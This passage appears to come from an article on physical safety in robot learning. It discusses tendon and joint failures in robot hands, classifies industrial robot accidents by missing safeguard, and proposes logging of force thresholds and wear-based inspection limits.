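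Robot hands have more parts that can fail than arms do. If each driven joint had an illustrative 0.1% risk of failure per hour, a hand with 20 joints would run for an average of 50 hours before one failed, compared with 143 hours for an arm with seven. Many hands also use thin tendons to move the fingers, and these can stretch or snap.

OpenAI trained its 2018 and 2019 robot-hand policies in simulation, then ran them on a real tendon-driven hand. This kept the real hand from making the erratic movements of early training, when a policy is most likely to force a joint against its stop. The final tests still put load on the tendons, and a policy trained in a simulator that leaves out friction or slack may learn movements that put more strain on the real hand.

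Replacing a worn tendon halfway through a comparison can also bias the results, as with Google's gripper fingers. Recording each repair and the hours of use before it would take almost no extra work and would let readers check for this bias.

### Sorting the failures

The table groups the main cases by type of failure. The last column is a judgment based on short accident summaries, and a full investigation might change it.

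| Case | Type of failure | Missing or inadequate safeguard | Would a force or speed limit have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama, 2016 | Person inside the guarded area | Lockout | Low speed might have given time to escape |
| Watching a repair, 2018 | Person inside the guarded area | Not recorded | Low speed perhaps, a force limit probably not |
| Laser repair, 2019 | Person inside the guarded area, limit set for the wrong hazard | Interlock monitored only the door | Yes, if active with the door closed |
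| Sensor cleaning, 2024 | Person inside the guarded area | Lockout | Unclear from the summary |
| Figure AI's refrigerator (alleged) | Limit absent or switched off | Barriers and a reliable emergency stop, according to the complaint | Yes, if independent of the fault |
| Google's gripper fingers | Slow wear | Regular inspection | No |

Most of the injuries that the records describe in any detail happened to people inside the guarded area, some of whom had climbed past the guard. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts how Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, jumped over a fence in 1981 that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it. The robot crushed him, and his colleagues did not know how to switch it off. A laboratory that trains an arm overnight should make sure everyone who can enter the room knows how to stop the arm.

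In 2017, a worker was adjusting guide rails inside a cell when an overhead robot started its cycle and pinned the worker against a conveyor. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot* describes a puncture wound to the chest. If a pointed part made the contact, a limit on total force would have offered little protection, as with the probe in 2018. Covering or rounding the part could have reduced the injury even after every other safeguard had failed, so a guarded robot can still need blunt surfaces.

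On July 21, 1984, a hydraulic robot pinned a 34-year-old die-cast operator between its rear end and a safety pole, according to the *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute. He died five days later. Posch writes that he had crossed the safety rail to clean up scrap metal and apparently thought the back of the robot was safe. The pole was itself part of the safety equipment. A force limit at the gripper would not have covered this contact, and such a gap is easy to miss because the limit works as designed. A learning arm with a force sensor only at its wrist has the same gap at the elbow.

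Missing or disabled limits are a particular risk in research, because strict limits often interfere with the task. If users raise a Franka arm's collision thresholds for an insertion task and forget to lower them afterward, the next experiment will run without the protection that people nearby expect. Software that saves the thresholds with each training run, and blocks the run if they differ from an approved list, would catch this mistake.

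Slow wear needs a limit based on use instead of force. A program can count grasps or hours and stop for an inspection, for example every 500 grasps if performance has been known to drop after 800. Wear can also cause one of the other failures. If a brake wears enough to double an arm's stopping distance, every separation distance calculated for the new brake becomes too short, even though nobody has changed the policy or the settings.
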